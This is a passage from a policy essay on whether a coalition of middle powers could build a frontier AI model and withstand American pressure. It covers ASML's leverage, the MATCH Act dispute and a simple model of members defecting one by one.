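xAI's history is more encouraging for a newcomer. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and in July 2025 Grok 4 led Artificial Analysis's main index for a short time. A company with a great deal of money, a rapidly built data centre and experienced researchers thus needed about two years to reach the top, which is the time Leicht allows a coalition. But it did not stay there, and by 2026 it was renting out a large cluster to Anthropic.

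Amazon is a third example. It owns some of the world's largest data centres and designs its own chips, but its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it appeared on 1 December. Amazon may have a better model, so this is weaker evidence than Meta's results.

Unlike a coalition, these companies could buy chips without a foreign government's permission, and each had a single management that could change course in a day. Their problems came from choosing the wrong methods, losing good people or organising research badly. A coalition could make the same mistakes, and correcting them would involve several governments.

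Computing power still matters for the Chinese laboratories. A good team can do more with each chip, but it still falls behind when it has too few. Moonshot had to turn customers away, and expects to release models half as often without its rented chips.

### What small programmes can't show about a large one

No national programme outside the United States and China has produced a frontier model, and most have not come within a year of one. South Korea, France and Switzerland have capable engineers, and their programmes did roughly what their budgets allowed. This is strong evidence that a single middle power that plans to spend a few hundred million or a few billion dollars would not reach the frontier either. It would probably end up with a respectable model, a trained team and a product for local needs.

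The same results are weak evidence of what a coalition with $500 billion could achieve. Nobody has tried to build one, and both supporters and sceptics would have predicted that a country spending a thousandth of that sum would not reach the frontier. The small budgets do support Leicht's prediction that governments won't pay for more.

China's success is also partly the success of having many attempts. Suppose that a well-funded laboratory has a 20% chance of staying within a few months of the frontier, and that the laboratories succeed or fail independently. With five of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

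1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67,

or 67%. A coalition that puts all its money into one laboratory has only the 20%. People who look at China today see Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and tend to forget the companies that fell behind. The same is true of the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead while Meta and xAI, with similar ambitions, do not.

A coalition could run several competing teams, as South Korea does, and give most of the chips to whichever does best. It would then need more top researchers, who are already its scarcest resource. Its members would also have to accept that another country's team might win, which would be difficult for governments that joined to support their own national champion.

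## Whether a coalition would hold under American pressure

A coalition could raise the money and hire good researchers but still fail if its members left one by one. Leicht calls political support the project's biggest uncertainty. He expects the original motive to fade during the two years or so before the coalition has a frontier model. He also expects AI to become less popular and individual members to try to leave. The United States would have good reasons to help them leave.

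### Threats and offers

Washington could block chip sales to the project, and American laboratories could refuse to rent it their coding agents. Leicht also expects pressure in areas largely unrelated to AI, such as trade and security. A tariff on cars would give German carmakers a reason to lobby against the project. A government that relies on American troops or intelligence might give way before Washington carried out any threat. US officials briefed Britain on the cryptographic weaknesses that American laboratories found in 2026, and a country at odds with Washington could not count on such a briefing.

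The United States could also apply financial pressure. guywj's *The Long Peace That Isn't* points to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, which has cut off Iran and Russia. SWIFT is a Belgian company under EU law, so it would be hard to use against the EU. But the US government can forbid American banks and companies from dealing with a foreign organisation or its staff, as it has done with judges of the International Criminal Court. Such a ban would immediately disrupt a laboratory that rents American cloud services and buys American chips.

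Offers to individual members may work better than threats. Leicht imagines Washington offering Britain huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse. The offer would cost the US government little, since private companies would pay for the data centres. Washington has also divided the EU before. Negele and colleagues note that a Biden-era rule, since revoked, limited how many advanced chips 18 of the 27 member states could buy. A similar rule could exempt countries that stayed out of the project.

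### Who would join

Leicht wants a small coalition of democracies, because losing a member later would do more harm than starting without it. The table combines his view of each candidate with the strengths Guy Ward-Jackson (guywj) lists from Judith Dada's article in *The Economist*.

| Candidate | Main contribution | Likely to join at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Money, industry, Dutch lithography machines | Yes |
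| Canada | Researchers, energy, sites for data centres | Yes |
| Australia | Sites for data centres | Yes |
| Britain | Researchers, security expertise, a capable civil service | Doubtful |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment | Doubtful |
| South Korea | Fast memory for AI chips | Doubtful |

He doubts the last three because they need American security guarantees and because of the state of their relations with Washington. He adds that this could change quickly, as it did for Canada. Countries that joined later would pay more to join. Others could contribute money for access one level below the members', without full voting rights.

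Japan and South Korea hold two of the strongest positions in the chip supply chain, but they are among the countries least able to defy Washington, so the coalition's first members would have money and lithography machines but no control over memory.

### How the coercion shield would work

Leicht's answer to a chip embargo is what he calls a "coercion shield". It has four steps:

1. The members agree that if Washington blocks chip sales to the project, they will restrict what American chip companies need: lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asia joins, memory.
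2. Nvidia, which would lose its supply of chips, sees that it has more to fear from the dispute than from the project.
3. Nvidia urges the US government to let the sales continue.
4. American officials, who expect the project to fail anyway, decide that tolerating it is easier than risking their own supply.

The demand is modest, since Washington only has to go on allowing a profitable trade, but the threat would be hard to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. It makes about 70 a year, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute. Withholding new machines would slow the growth of chip production, but those already in Taiwan would keep working. Withholding maintenance would hurt sooner, because ASML's engineers work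 alongside the machines and have skills that others can learn only by experience. But a stoppage in Taiwan would also cut off the three million chips the coalition wants to buy, so its members would have to convince Washington that they would carry out the threat even though it would wreck their own project.

Nvidia is also a less useful ally than it was in June. Reports have linked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang told lawmakers he did not believe she was a spy, according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang heads to Congress as spy scandal raises security questions* (2026) reported that members of both parties want answers about this and about Nvidia's compliance with export controls, and that the Democrats, who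 take over both houses of Congress in January, have promised more hearings.

The company still has President Trump's support. He vouched for Huang, who then returned to his post, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). Because Trump's Commerce Department licenses chip exports, his support may matter more than the anger in Congress. But a company under investigation over where its chips went is in a poor position to argue for a foreign project that American security officials distrust.

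### What ASML has been worth to the Dutch

The United States began pressuring the Netherlands over ASML in 2018, at first about EUV machines and later about deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still print fairly advanced chips.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government blocks EUV sales to China |
| October 2022 | Washington restricts its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China and asks allies to follow |
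| January 2023 | The two governments reach an unpublished deal on DUV machines |
| June 2023 | The Dutch require licences for the most advanced DUV machines |
| October 2023 | Washington claims control over some less advanced Dutch DUV machines |
| January 2024 | The Dutch revoke licences they had issued for sales to China |
| September 2024 | The Dutch adopt controls that match the American ones |

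Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both countries to find out whether ASML had given the Dutch any bargaining power. Some signs suggest it did. Washington restricted American companies first, which one official publicly called a "down payment" on Dutch support. ASML also gained time to sell to China, whose share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

The interviews suggest otherwise. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch withdrew the extra licences soon after Washington learned of them. At any time, the Americans could have used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. One official called it a "pistol on the table". The Americans held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and some now wish they had moved faster. None of the former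 US officials gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting.

This weakens the argument for the coercion shield, because the outcome depended mostly on American goodwill towards allies, and a coalition could not expect much of that from the administration that issued the June order. The case is only a partial test, though, because the Dutch negotiated alone and never openly threatened to withhold machines from American companies.

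Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a country real influence only if

- the stronger state cannot easily replace it;
- losing it would cost the stronger state more than the weaker one;
- the weaker state can withstand retaliation, at least for a while.

The only requirement ASML clearly meets is being hard to replace. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines, and the company builds them under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, Washington could block the parts, and ASML could not make new EUV machines for anyone. Negele and colleagues add that Europe relies on the United States for security, cloud services and energy, and that export controls are still mainly a national matter, so a coalition relying on European machines for protection would depend on the Dutch government alone.

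By contrast, when Washington raised tariffs in 2025, China used its hold over critical minerals as leverage, and the two governments agreed a truce that autumn. China processes 92% of the world's supply of these minerals, according to guywj. It could take the risk of confronting Washington because it does not depend on American troops or intelligence. Adding members to a coalition would spread the harm from American retaliation, but Europe's armies would still depend on the United States.

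The EU can also use access to its market as leverage. Negele and colleagues put EU trade with the United States at $976 billion in 2024, more than Mexico's or Canada's, and expect American AI companies to need foreign customers to recover their training costs. A hopeful research project at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) starts from the idea that countries can have far more leverage than their diplomatic weight suggests. But market access is less useful as leverage against a government that has decided to put security ahead of companies' profits than against the companies themselves.

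### The MATCH Act

A new dispute will test whether European countries can resist American pressure better together. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they failed to, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). ASML got nearly a third of its revenue from China last year and could lose up to $9 billion in sales under the bill, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

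The Dutch have been much more defiant than in 2023. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the government would try to stop the MATCH Act from taking effect even if Congress passed it (Xinhua, *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act*, 2026). He is working with the European Commission, Germany and France and is considering countermeasures (Reuters, relayed in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). Brussels is also weighing retaliation (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation*, 2026). In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

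Congress has been moving the other way. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed bills to tighten limits on chip sales to China, which committee members want to include in the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Germany and France have not had to give up anything for European unity so far. The Dutch are also defending ASML's sales, while the coercion shield would require them to sacrifice some. If Europe can't stay together over the MATCH Act, it is hard to see how it would over a frontier project. The dispute also means Washington could offer to go easy on ASML if the Netherlands left the coalition.

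### Bargaining for access first

guywj concedes that ASML gave the Dutch almost no influence and even attracted more American pressure. In his view this is because one country can't withstand retaliation in trade, finance and security together. He would therefore have Europe, East Asia, Canada and Britain bargain together for access to American models before they build anything. Both plans need the same alliance, he argues, and bargaining is far cheaper.

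The cost argument is strong, but the two plans need slightly different alliances. The EU, Canada and Australia could start building with money alone, whereas a bargaining bloc has little to bargain with unless Japan and South Korea join from the start. The bloc may also be easier to break up. A member that joined to get access has no reason to stay once Washington offers it access separately, and it has no money in the project to lose.

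Leicht's position is closer to this plan than the exchange suggests. In *Import Imperatives* he wrote that he and many others had urged middle powers to build up their negotiating leverage. But under the coercion shield, they would use that leverage to get chips rather than models.

### The option of turning to China

Forethought also advises against building a frontier system, and proposes a stronger threat. It argues that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, so they should give that help and demand access to frontier AI in return, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refuses, they should be ready to work with China instead and, as a last resort, to sell it their chips and chipmaking equipment. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today.

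A threat on this scale would certainly get attention, because carrying it out would take supplies away from the United States and give them to its main rival. Smaller steps are already possible. *The Rise of Middle Power Realism* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Canada agreed a preliminary deal in January 2026 to admit 49,000 Chinese electric cars at a 6.1% tariff, while the United States charges 100%.

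Lithography machines are a much more serious matter than cars. To make the threat believable, a government would have to build ties with Beijing well in advance, and those ties would give Washington a security reason to withhold its best models. Washington could also obstruct the sale because ASML's machines contain American parts. China could treat its new partners no better than Washington does. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how Beijing uses its near-monopoly on rare earths to coerce other states. A country that wanted only Chinese models could download the published ones without changing sides.

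Forethought lists wider risks of strengthening middle powers. Several strong powers may be more likely to go to war, race to build dangerous technology, or fail to contain biological weapons. Under one of its proposals, allies that supply chips would demand "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if Washington later broke its promise. The switches would make a deal enforceable, but a false alarm or a stolen code could cause a catastrophe, and no American government is likely to accept them.

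### When one member leaves

A member's choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let *V* be what the project is worth to its members if it succeeds, *s* one member's share, and *q* the chance of success. Let *O* be the value of the American offer and *P* the penalties the member avoids by leaving. It should stay if

*s* × *V* × *q* > *O* + *P*.

Suppose success is worth $1 trillion, which five members would split equally, getting $200 billion each. If all five stay, the chance of success is 50%, so each share has an expected value of $100 billion. The members differ in how much they depend on the United States, so *O* + *P* is $105 billion for the most exposed member and $85 billion, $60 billion, $25 billion and $15 billion for the others. Assume for now that nobody takes over the share of a member that leaves.

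| Members remaining | Chance of success | Average value of a share | *O* + *P* for the most exposed member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | $100 billion | $105 billion | Leaves |
| 4 | 40% | $80 billion | $85 billion | Leaves |
| 3 | 28% | $56 billion | $60 billion | Leaves |
| 2 | 10% | $20 billion | $25 billion | Leaves |

Only one of the five members wanted to leave at first, but its departure made the project less attractive to the next, and so on until one was left. If the American package for the first member had been worth $95 billion, all five would have stayed. Washington can therefore break up the whole coalition by offering its weakest member slightly more than that member would gain by staying.

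Real members wouldn't be equal. The Netherlands has about a twentieth of the combined economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia, and a matching share would be worth only $25 billion on average in this example. But the shield depends on Dutch export licences, so if the Netherlands left, everyone's chances would fall far more than its size suggests. Dividing ownership by financial contribution would therefore give too little to the member whose departure would do the most harm.

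### Ways to keep members in

Leicht proposes that governments hand over most of the money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form that a departing member can't take back. The remaining members would then lose less when one leaves. If the chance of success fell only to 46% after the first departure, each share would still be worth $92 billion, and the member with an $85 billion alternative would stay. Early payment also removes a reason to leave. If each member still owed $20 billion, staying would be worth only $80 billion even with all five in the coalition, and two members would want to leave immediately.

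Money is the easiest commitment to lock in. A government that leaves the coalition can still cut the electricity to a data centre on its soil, and no fund can hold its future export licences. The EU could partly solve this with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows joint countermeasures if a qualified majority of member states agrees, so no single government can veto them. Dubach notes that by early 2026 the EU had threatened to use it, but making that threat is a much smaller step than stopping ASML's deliveries.

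A member that left would also lose its ownership stake, which discourages members from leaving. If leavers kept their shares, the first to go would lose only $20 billion, because its $200 billion share would have a 40% chance of paying off instead of 50%. Four of the five members would accept an American offer on those terms. If leavers forfeit their shares and the rest divide them, each of the other four would hold $250 billion after one departure, worth $100 billion at a 40% chance of success, and none of them would leave.

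The coalition would be easiest to break before its laboratory had produced a model, because shares in the laboratory would then be worth little to a finance minister. Governments that wanted a firmer commitment could sign a treaty without an exit clause, like the one that kept Britain in the Concorde project.

Leicht also wants each country to appoint a "project czar", a senior politician with a team of experts who would help the project and the government understand each other. The ASML affair shows why this might help. The Dutch government was surprised by how many machines ASML had sold to China, and one former US official said a Dutch commitment had been "garbled". A czar can prevent such misunderstandings but can't make a bad deal attractive, and may lose the job at the next election.

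The $80 billion that Leicht sets aside for lower energy bills and payments to host regions would address domestic opposition rather than American pressure, by making it harder for an opposition party to campaign against the project. American threats might have the same effect. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that resisting the MATCH Act was a matter of national interest, not party politics, and a government that gave in to open bullying could lose votes. A quiet and generous American offer is probably a greater danger to the coalition because it would not provoke that anger.

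Members could also pay each other to stay. In the example, the first member would have stayed for a little over $5 billion, and the other four stood to lose a combined $215 billion if it left. They could match the American offer cheaply if they knew about it. But any member could then invent or exaggerate an offer to get paid, so the coalition would need a rule that members disclose the terms of any offer in writing.

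### Evidence to look for

If the MATCH Act became law at the end of December and the 150 days ran from then, they would end in late May 2027. Dutch compliance by that date would repeat the outcome of 2024. It would be much more encouraging if the Netherlands refused and the EU imposed countermeasures that cost German and French exporters money, then kept them in place after the United States retaliated.

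A government turning down a good separate offer would also be a strong sign that a coalition would hold. Britain is the obvious case, because Leicht thinks it has the best chance of getting such an offer. For the coercion shield, the most useful sign would be a South Korean promise to decide on memory exports jointly with Europe, since that would add a second chokepoint and a member with a great deal to lose.

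Governments could test their resolve for far less than $500 billion by paying into a common fund with no right to a refund. Ten billion dollars would cover about a month of Leicht's project. If they can't agree to contribute that much while American chips are still for sale, they are unlikely to agree to contribute the rest during an embargo.
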